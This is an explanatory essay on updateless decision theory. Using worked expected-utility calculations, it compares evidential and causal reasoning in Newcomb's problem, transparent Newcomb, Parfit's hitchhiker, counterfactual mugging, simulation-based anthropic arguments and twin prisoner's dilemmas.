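# Updatelessness as Self-Modification: Advance Commitment, Transparent Newcomb Problems, Twin Dilemmas and the "Son of EDT"

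## What do the standard theories of choice say, and where does updating come in?

Updatelessness is an idea from decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcome. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities when it learns something, then picks whatever looks best by the revised ones. An updateless agent works out which overall plan looks best by the probabilities it held before it learned anything, then carries out the part of that plan that fits what it has seen. Most of the time the two behave alike. They differ when somebody can predict the agent, or when copies of the agent face the same choice. In those cases, the updateless agent will sometimes turn down money that it can plainly see.

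A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A conditional probability, P(A | B), is the probability of A supposing that B holds, which equals the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. A prior is a probability that an agent holds before some observation. To update is to replace the prior with the probability conditional on what the agent observed.

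A student in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't; failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. To illustrate updating, we can add a mother who thinks there is a 50% chance that her daughter will study. The mother's prior probability that her daughter passes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If she sees her daughter studying, she updates it to (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9.

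Whether the student passes depends on whether she studies. That is why it would be a mistake for her to reason that studying wastes an evening if she is going to pass, and also wastes it if she is going to fail, so she shouldn't study. Everyone accepts this, but decision theorists have never agreed on which kind of dependence counts.

### Two theories of dependence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts an act as evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Write s for a possible state of the world and U(a, s) for the utility of doing a when s is the case. The expected utility of a is then

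EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s), where the states s are ones that the act has no causal influence over.

The sums run over all the states and differ only in the probability. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent lets the act it is considering change its belief about the hidden state of the world (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*).

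CDT can't use "she passes" as a state, because studying influences whether she passes. In David Lewis's version of CDT, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, each state is instead a full hypothesis about what depends causally on what. The student might assign a probability of 20% to passing whatever she does, 70% to passing only if she studies, and 10% to failing whatever she does. With these probabilities, the CDT formula again gives 0.1 and −0.6. The theories agree as long as an act is evidence only of its own effects.

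### Newcomb's problem

The standard theories of choice disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has gone and the contents will not change. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which the predictor's past forecasts were right 99% of the time.

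| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, and the values are

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

A CDT agent has some probability p that the box is full, and keeps it the same whichever act it considers:

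- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

If p is one half, the expected value is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, and two-boxing is $1,000 better for every other p too. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The EDT agent takes only one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

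The case for two-boxing is that a friend who could see into the closed box and wanted you to be rich would advise you to take both boxes, whatever the closed one contained. The case for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who does it leaves with a million. Two-boxers reply that one-boxers were offered a better pair of options and chose the worse of the two. In a 2009 survey of philosophers cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and the rest committed to neither.

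Critics of EDT point to a different puzzle. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is a sign of infection. With the numbers Everitt and colleagues choose, an EDT agent values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it abstains, while a CDT agent values them at −4 and −5 and pets the kitten. Most people switch to favoring CDT in this case, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is definitive.

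One defense of EDT shows why updating matters. An act has value as news only if the agent does not already have the news. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can inspect the beliefs and desires that produce its choice. The predictor relied on those same beliefs and desires, so once the agent has taken them into account, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, and an EDT agent would two-box after all. It is doubtful that real agents know themselves that well, as several of Eells's critics objected. But he was right that an EDT agent's choice can depend on what it has already conditioned on, which is a separate matter from whether it reasons by evidence or by causes.

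### Actions and policies

An agent that will observe something before it acts can wait, update on the observation, and then choose an action. Or it can choose a policy beforehand, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. Statisticians have long worked with such rules. In an example from Lim and Park's *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), a drug regulator may publish its rule for approving drugs before it has any trial results, and then prefer not to follow the rule once it has them. Judging a policy ex ante means judging it by the prior, before the results come in.

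An updateless agent carries out the policy that is best ex ante, whatever it has since observed. The best-known such proposal is the computer scientist Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by its prior beliefs.

An agent can still work out what a policy is worth by either the evidential or the causal method. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) combines the two distinctions. In the table, E[U given …] is expected utility on the stated condition, a is an action, o an observation and π a policy. The "do" marks an intervention, which means the agent treats the item in brackets as set from outside and so learns nothing from it about what would normally have produced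 it. The behaviour shown is for the ordinary Newcomb problem.

| | Updating | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given a, o]: one-boxes | E[U given π]: one-boxes |
| Causal | E[U given do(a), o]: two-boxes | E[U given do(π)]: one-boxes |

Plain "EDT" and "CDT" are the theories in the left-hand column. (MacDermott and colleagues add a functional family, for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which relies on a logical notion of causation instead of the physical one.)

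Evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) each have an updating and an updateless version, and all four are different theories. An updating EDT agent one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so one-boxing there doesn't show that an agent is updateless. When both boxes are transparent, the updating EDT agent takes both, while the updateless one leaves the $1,000. Being updateless doesn't settle whether to reason evidentially or causally, because updateless EDT and updateless CDT differ on how an agent should treat an exact copy of itself.

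The updateless causal agent is the odd case, because refusing to update makes a difference in the ordinary Newcomb problem even though there is nothing to observe. This agent evaluates its policy as something already in place when the predictor went to work, and a policy in place by then does cause the prediction. The difference depends entirely on this timing. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a causal agent keeps updating, and intervenes only on its actions from now on, then choosing a whole policy gives it the same expectations as choosing the next action. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updatelessness in general requires an agent both to choose the policy and to stop conditioning on what it has observed.

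### When planning and updating agree

In ordinary cases there is no conflict between planning ahead and responding to evidence, so economists and statisticians haven't overlooked one.

Suppose a walker will hear a weather forecast tomorrow that is equally likely to predict rain or dry weather. The chance of rain is 80% after a forecast of rain and 10% after a dry forecast. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1, getting soaked −4, and staying dry without an umbrella 0. After a forecast of rain, the expected utility is −1 with the umbrella and −3.2 without it. After a dry forecast, it is −1 with the umbrella and −0.4 without it. A walker who updates on the forecast therefore carries the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain. A walker who plans tonight compares four policies. Carrying the umbrella only after a forecast of rain has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.7.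 This is better than always carrying it (−1), never carrying it (−1.8), or carrying it only after a dry forecast (−2.1), so planning and updating give the same answer.

The reason is general. The prior value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(o) · [ Σ P(s | o) · U(π(o), s) ]

where the outer sum runs over observations, the inner one over states, and π(o) is the action that the policy prescribes after o. Each observation has its own term, and π(o) turns up in that term and nowhere else. So the planner can fill in the policy one line at a time. The factor P(o) makes a term larger or smaller without changing which action is best within it, and the part in square brackets is just what an updating agent maximises once it has seen o. The best policy consists of the best updated actions.

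This agreement depends on two assumptions. The probability of each observation must not vary with the policy, and the prospects after one observation must not vary with what the policy prescribes after another. Loosely, nothing in the world may depend on what the agent would do in branches that did not occur. Lim and Park build both assumptions into their model, where the state of the world alone fixes how the data come out, and the payoff depends on the action and the state. They treat the agreement as well known for an agent with a single prior. It can fail for other reasons, for instance if the agent has a set of priors, but those failures have nothing to do with predictors. The presence of other people does not by itself make it fail. In the models of *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020), a sender designs the signal that the receiver will see, and a receiver who maximises expected utility and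 updates in the standard way still has no reason to depart from the plan.

Adding a predictor changes this. Suppose the walker has a neighbour who is an excellent judge of character. If the forecast is for rain, the neighbour charges 2 units to anyone who would have gone out without an umbrella after a dry forecast. This lowers the expected value of the previously best policy by 1, to −1.7. Always carrying the umbrella is still worth −1, so it is now the best plan. Now suppose the forecast is dry. The neighbour will charge nothing, and leaving the umbrella at home is worth −0.4, against −1 for carrying it. An updating walker therefore leaves it at home. An updateless walker follows the best plan and carries it, even though the fine could only have been charged if the forecast had been for rain.

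### A rule, or a change of agent?

Tonight the walker would want a device that forced him to take the umbrella tomorrow. A CDT agent is in the same position before Newcomb's predictor arrives. Everitt and colleagues offer such an agent a contract that costs $300,000 and adds a $2,000 penalty for two-boxing. If the offer comes before the prediction, the agent signs because it values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. An EDT agent refuses the contract because it expects to one-box anyway.

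Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent that has made no advance commitment can still act on the best disposition when the time comes, because on their view acting on the best policy is part of choosing rationally. Many causal decision theorists would disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the moment arrives. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly attributes the puzzling advice to something like cooperation with one's past self, not to decision theory proper. An evidential agent that expects to meet predictors and copies may also have reason to modify itself, and "son of EDT" is the name for whatever it would become. This leaves open whether updatelessness is a rule of choice that binds every rational agent, prepared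 or not, or a change that an updating agent would make to itself if it had the chance in time.

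## How does choosing a policy in advance change the answer once the boxes are transparent?

When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidential agent can see whether the million is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. It therefore takes both boxes, though it would take only one if the closed box were opaque. The best plan made beforehand is still to take one box, so it now differs from the best choice on the spot.

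Suppose the small box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty. The agent then looks into both boxes and chooses. The predictor has a 99% chance of correctly forecasting what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whether that is taking one box or both.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1976), one of the papers that set out causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares credit a 2006 book by Gary Drescher with the rule used here, under which the predictor considers only the agent's response to a full box.

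### The value of the four policies

The agent may see that the large box is full or that it is empty, and in either case it may take one box, meaning the large one, or both. That makes four policies. An agent that takes one box when the large box is empty gets nothing.

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
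| One box | One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 |
| Both | Both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Both | One box | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,010 |

The best plan is to leave the $1,000 behind if the large box is full and take it if the large box is empty. Almost all of the difference between plans comes from the response to a full box, because an agent that would take only the large box sees it full 99% of the time, while an agent that would take both sees it full 1% of the time.

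Planning and updating agree in ordinary cases partly because the probability of each observation is the same under every policy. They disagree here because the probability of a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing it.

### Why CDT and EDT take both boxes

Now suppose the agent has made no plan and sees a full box. A CDT agent holds the contents fixed and gets $1,001,000 from taking both boxes, against $1,000,000 from taking one. An EDT agent gets the same two numbers. In the ordinary problem, one-boxing was good news because it made a full box more probable. Here the agent has already conditioned on the full box, and the probability can't go any higher than 1. (Yudkowsky and Soares add the proviso that the EDT agent must not have been certain beforehand that it would take one box, since it can't condition on an act to which it gives no probability.)

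If the box is empty, both agents compare $1,000 with nothing and again take both boxes. So their policy is the third line of the table. The predictor can work this out, so these agents find an empty box 99 times in 100.

The Arbital article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* raises a difficulty for people who favour EDT because one-boxers end up rich. In the transparent problem, EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents, so these people have to explain why their argument doesn't count here. The natural explanation is the one CDT's defenders gave all along, that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people and the agent can do nothing about it by the time of the choice. That may well be right, but it is awkward for somebody who rejected the same explanation in the ordinary problem.

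Seeing inside the large box also affects agents' expected winnings differently. A CDT agent expects $11,000 whether the box is opaque or transparent. An EDT agent expects $990,000 if the box is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, a loss of $979,000. An agent that follows the best plan expects $990,000 if the box is opaque and $990,010 if it is transparent. It gains $10 because, on the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent sees this and takes the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts this gain in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which recommends the same action in each case, on the principle that a good theory should do better with more information.

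Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, but the blindfold helps only if the predictor foresaw it and forecast what the agent would do without looking. If the predictor instead forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, putting on the blindfold afterwards changes nothing. An EDT agent would do even better by committing, before it looks, to take only the large box if it is full. That raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. A CDT agent would also commit if it could do so before the predictor makes the forecast.

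### When the predictor tests a different response

The right policy depends on which response the predictor cares about, and a small change of wording can reverse it.

Suppose the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is now to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty, which has an ex ante value of 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,990. Always taking one box is worth $990,000, always taking both is worth $11,000, and the policy that was best under the original rule is worth only $10,990. An updateless agent that sees a full box therefore takes both, as CDT and EDT recommend. If it sees an empty box, it leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. That looks even stranger than giving up $1,000 out of $1,001,000, though it happens to this agent only 1% of the time.

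If the predictor requires one-boxing in both cases, the best policy is to take one box whatever the agent sees, which yields $990,000. So updatelessness does not always favor taking one box in transparent problems. The agent has to know what the predictor responds to, or at least assign probabilities to the possibilities.

Several philosophers used a looser rule, on which the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take one box, without specifying whether the agent sees that box full or empty. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent takes one box if the large box is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes one. Every forecast is wrong, which contradicts the stipulation that the predictor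 is accurate. An agent that takes one box exactly when the large box is full poses a milder problem. Either forecast would come true, so the looser rule doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the contradiction by barring agents from contrary policies. Drescher's rule avoids it without barring any policies. MacDermott and colleagues generalise the fix, proposing that a forecast should depend on the agent's policy rather than on the decision the agent makes after seeing the forecast's results.

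### The hitchhiker

People who would take both boxes often feel differently about a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city for $1,000, which the agent can pay only on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and will drive off if she thinks the agent won't pay. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, should the agent pay?

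CDT and EDT agents don't pay, because the ride is over and paying would only lose them $1,000. Since they can foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case "precisely equivalent" to the transparent Newcomb problem, and the arithmetic supports this. The policy of paying is worth 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990. The policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to both gives $990,010 and $11,000, the values in the first and third lines of the table. The other two lines have no counterpart, because an agent left in the desert has no choice to make.

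Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people react differently to the two cases because of framing, since death in the desert is vivid and so is a visible $1,000. They also allow that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, because the agent would be cheating somebody who saved its life. I think this second explanation should be kept separate from the first. If we would pay out of gratitude or honesty, then our intuition about the hitchhiker is no evidence about what a purely self-interested agent should do, and it doesn't support leaving the $1,000 in front of an indifferent predictor.

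### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent problem, an agent's policy affects what it is likely to see. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, the policy doesn't change those probabilities, but planning in advance still gives a different answer from updating first. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version with small stakes. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all this.

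Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so any agent that wants money would like to be one that pays. If the coin then lands heads, paying costs $10 and brings in nothing, since the $100 was only on offer after tails. CDT and EDT agents both refuse at that point, but an updateless agent still pays.

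The coin is fair whatever the agent's policy is, so the policy doesn't affect what the agent observes. But it does affect the payment after tails, which depends on what the agent would do after heads. The walker's neighbour used the same kind of dependence by fining people on rainy days for what they would have done on dry ones.

### UDT 1.1 as a formula

UDT 1.1, the version of Wei Dai's theory that chooses a whole policy at once, covers both problems with one formula. Demski and colleagues write it, apart from some quotation marks, as

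π* = argmax E_p(u | π* = π), with π ranging over all policies in Π.

Here π* is the agent's actual policy, u is utility, and E_p is the expectation under the prior p. The condition π* = π means "my policy is π". The argmax selects the policy with the highest expected utility. The agent uses its observations only afterwards, to look up what that policy prescribes.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, Π has four members and the expectation is

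E_p(u | π) = P(full | π) · u(full, π(full)) + P(empty | π) · u(empty, π(empty)).

The probability P(full | π) is 0.99 if π one-boxes when the large box is full and 0.01 if it two-boxes. With these probabilities and the amounts in the boxes, the four policies have the values in the table, so π* takes one box when the large one is full and both when it is empty.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent has a decision to make only after heads, so Π has two members:

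E_p(u | pay) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45

E_p(u | refuse) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.

So π* pays. The earlier version, UDT 1.0, uses the same prior but selects one action at a time. It gives the same answers as UDT 1.1 in both problems and fails only when an agent's separate choices have to be coordinated.

An updateless agent still uses evidence, as an example in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of the theory, shows. Balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to give the proportion of red balls left in the urn: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. An agent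 that updated would reach the same probabilities. Dai's agent gives them because they are the best responses to what it has seen, without ever calculating them as its beliefs.

By the same reasoning, an updateless agent looking at a full box would accept a bet that the box is full, since "bet on full when I see it full" is a good policy. The agent knows the million is there, but it doesn't treat that as settled when it compares policies, because how often the million is there depends on its policy.

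### Who gets the gains?

Both problems ask the agent to give up money it could keep. An agent that leaves $1,000 in a transparent box usually has a million dollars in its hands, whereas an agent that pays $10 after heads gets nothing in return. The $100 would have gone to a version of the agent in a branch where the coin landed tails, and the agent that pays knows the coin landed heads.

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which updateless reasoning benefits the agent making the decision, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which it benefits other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. His all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before it chooses. His mixed-upside example is counterfactual mugging.

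The transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker belong with the all-upside cases, at least when the predictor is perfect. A one-boxer then always gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer always gets $1,000, so the better policy never leaves its follower worse off. With 99% accuracy, one-boxing becomes a slight gamble. If the predictor is wrong about a one-boxer, the agent finds an empty box and leaves with $1,000, whereas a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 from a mistake. One-boxing on a full box is still the better plan as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

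A reader replied to Demski that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case, and that the kinds differ in whether the deciding agent can make its own situation impossible by choosing otherwise. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments, saying that ruling out some possibilities is certainly an improvement with an all-upside commitment but an uncertain gamble with a mixed-upside one.

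An agent that sees a full box still gets the million if it takes both boxes, plus another $1,000. Its policy of taking one box gave it a 99% chance of seeing a full box in the first place. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy has no effect on its chance of seeing heads, which is always 50%. The all-upside label is therefore accurate about policies, but an updating agent that has seen the million and never made a plan won't be persuaded by that alone. Whether such an agent has a reason to leave the $1,000 is a further dispute.

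The distinction also affects how much depends on the prior. If the probability of heads is h, then paying in counterfactual mugging is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h dollars, which is positive only if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. Two agents who disagreed about the coin before the toss could rightly adopt opposite policies, and when it lands heads, nothing in the paying agent's actual situation shows that it was right. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of the agent's possible selves. In that comparison, the prior determines how much each self counts.

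Sometimes it isn't clear what the prior should be. Demski considers a predictor that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some very large number is prime. An agent could in principle calculate the answer, so its uncertainty is only computational. To treat the answer as uncertain, the agent has to ignore what it could work out, but if it ignores too much, it no longer understands the problem. Demski sees no natural cutoff, and asks how many rules of thumb for spotting primes the agent should be allowed to use. The difficulty is much milder in all-upside cases, because the same policy is better whatever the odds.

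### Could the agent be the predictor's simulation?

Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed a way for an agent to take one box and still update. The predictor may make its forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulation is good, an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, so it should give some credence to each.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the idea, starting with the ordinary Newcomb problem. A simulated agent that takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real large box, while an original that takes one box loses $1,000. If a CDT agent has a credence of one half in each possibility, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing remains better as long as the agent's credence that it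 is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

The argument carries over to transparent boxes, and there it has a curious twist. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation in which it shows the agent a full box, and then goes by what the simulated agent does. Consider a CDT agent that expects to take both boxes on seeing a full one. If it were the original, the simulation would already have taken both, and the real box would be empty. So the sight of a full box proves to this agent that it is the simulation. But a simulation should take one box, because that fills the real one. The plan to take both boxes undermines itself. An agent that expects to take one box, by contrast, would see a full box both as simulation and as original. At even credence, it calculates that one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,000, so it has no reason to change its mind. (The first figure is 999,000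 because an original that finds an empty box still collects $1,000.)

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that after tails the predictor simulates the agent being told that the coin landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" is then either the original after heads or a simulation after tails. If it assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, the same as the ex ante value.

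This agent updates on everything it observes, but it no longer concludes from seeing a full box that the real box is full, or from the word "heads" that the coin landed heads. The reply depends on the agent not having learned these things, so it gives an agent that *has* learned them no reason to forgo the money.

It also needs the simulated agent to care about the original's winnings, because the simulation stops running once the predictor has its answer, and the original collects the contents of the box. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, utility depends on the final outcome of the whole process, so a simulated agent values the original's winnings as if they were its own. An agent that cared only about what happens to its current instance would gain nothing by filling a box for the original, so it would take both boxes in case it is real.

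The choice can also depend on how the agent divides its credence between being real and being simulated. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin. After tails it simulates the agent and follows the result, and after heads it fills the box at random. The agent is in the position of Sleeping Beauty, who in a well-known puzzle may be woken once or twice and cannot tell which waking is which. "Halfers" keep a credence of one half in each result of the coin, which gives the agent a probability of 1/4 of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight the possibilities by how many instances of the agent each contains, which gives 1/3. If the prize is a million dollars, one-boxing is the better choice on either probability, but for smaller prizes the better choice can depend on which probability the agent uses. One-boxing is the best plan ex ante if the prize is above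 $2,000. A thirder CDT agent also takes one box above $2,000, but a halfer does so only above $3,000 and therefore departs from the best plan when the prize is between those sums.

Thirding matches the best plan because of a general result that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. If everything that depends on the agent does so through exact copies, then the best ex ante policy is always one that a thirder CDT agent could stick to. But the agent wouldn't necessarily choose that policy, because it might also be able to stick to worse ones. Cooper and colleagues describe a dilemma between twins in which one twin chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and tends to act like the other without matching her exactly. A CDT agent could stick to any of three policies here. It could cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best plan available,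 never cooperate, or cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst plan of all. An agent that has settled on the worst plan finds no single action that would improve matters, so the simulation argument gives it no reason to switch.

The predictor might not simulate anyone, either. It could rely on the agent's DNA, the agent's reputation, or a general theorem about agents of that kind. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because whether something counts as a copy of the agent depends only on how it behaves. The agent would then have to take seriously that it might *be* a line of reasoning in the predictor's head, which goes well beyond ordinary doubt about whether it is in a simulation. Someone who finds that absurd can still accept the reply, but only for predictors that run simulations.

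Even with that concession, a finite number of simulations can reproduce the predictor's behaviour exactly only if that behaviour is a certain kind of polynomial function of the agent's probabilities. Cooper and colleagues extend their results to smoother forms of dependence in general, and they can approximate any continuous one. But they show that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make CDT compatible with the best plan when the dependence is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make the predictor switch from one response to another.

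Their main model also gives the agent a single policy that can't vary with what it sees, and an appendix covers agents with several possible observations. But the transparent problem depends on differing observations, and the reply is most fragile there because it requires the original and the simulation to have the same evidence. Suppose the agent knows of some sign that only the original can see, such as a serial number on the real box that the predictor did not simulate. An updating agent that sees this sign knows that it is the original and that the million is really there, so it takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this will have left the large box empty.

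## When does a dilemma between twins call for updatelessness?

Two exact copies of an agent can predict each other, so a game between them resembles Newcomb's problem even if nobody has made a forecast. In the simplest such game, an EDT agent does as well as it could have done by planning ahead, so updatelessness adds nothing. Updatelessness starts to matter when the copies learn something that puts them in different positions.

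### The one-shot dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cares only about its own payoff. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the agent can see that its opponent runs the same source code. It knows that the code will produce the same policy in both of them, but it can find out what that policy is only by making its own decision.

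A CDT agent has some probability p that its twin will cooperate, and keeps it the same whichever act it considers:

- cooperate: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p
- defect: p × 5 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + 4p.

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and get 1.

For an EDT agent, either choice is conclusive evidence that the twin chooses the same. The outcomes that pay 5 and 0 require the twins to choose differently, so they have zero probability conditional on either choice. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 3 and defecting 1, so both twins cooperate and get 3.

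The twins need not be exactly alike. If they match with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m to an EDT agent and defecting is worth m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5 = 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. But the agent must be uncertain what its twin will do. If it already knew, its own act would give it no further evidence, and it would defect for the same reason as the CDT agent.

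### Why refusing to update changes nothing here

MacDermott and colleagues observe that updatelessness makes no difference in a twin version of any normal-form game. A normal-form game is a table like the one above, in which each player makes a single choice without observing anything first. Each policy is therefore just an action, and an updating agent has no observation to condition on. The evidential formulas for updating and updateless agents then give the same numbers, which in this dilemma are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

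The same holds for causal agents, so an updateless CDT agent defects against its twin. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because its policy causes the forecast there, but it does not cause its twin's policy, which comes from the twin's own copy of the code. Changing the policy in one machine would not affect the other.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent cooperates because it considers a different intervention, one that changes the policy its code produces wherever anyone runs it. This changes the twin's choice too. MacDermott and colleagues find that a version of FDT that updated would also cooperate. But they point out that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of such an intervention by observation or experiment.

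Their verdicts for the evidential and causal theories show that the two dilemmas test different things:

| | Transparent boxes, large one full | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one box | Defects |

The result about normal-form games doesn't settle what an agent should do when it reaches later moves and can still change its mind. Game theorists can also write a game with several moves in normal form, as a table that lists each player's complete plans as its options. But such a table represents each player as picking a plan once, at the start, which leaves no later chance to update.

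### When the twins move in turn

For example, the payoffs could stay the same while a fair coin picks one twin to move first, and the other sees that move before choosing.

Suppose the second twin is an updating EDT agent and sees the first cooperate. Its choice is no longer evidence about the first move, which it has already seen, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and defects. If it sees the first defect, it compares 0 with 1 and also defects. The first twin runs the same code and can predict this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both defect and get 1, though the same agents would each get 3 if neither could see the other's move.

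The first twin might not be able to work out what the second will do. Suppose it is sure that the second would answer defection with defection but thinks there is a probability q that the second would return cooperation. It then cooperates if 3q is greater than 1. Even then, the twins don't both cooperate, because an updating second twin defects, taking 5 and leaving the first with 0.

Now suppose an agent chooses a policy before the coin toss, and its twin will have the same one. The average payoffs are

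| When moving first | After cooperation | After defection | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Either | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Either | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Defect | Either | Cooperate | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 |
| Defect | Either | Defect | 1 |

Updating EDT agents follow the last line, which is the worst. An updateless EDT agent cooperates when it moves first and returns cooperation when it moves second.

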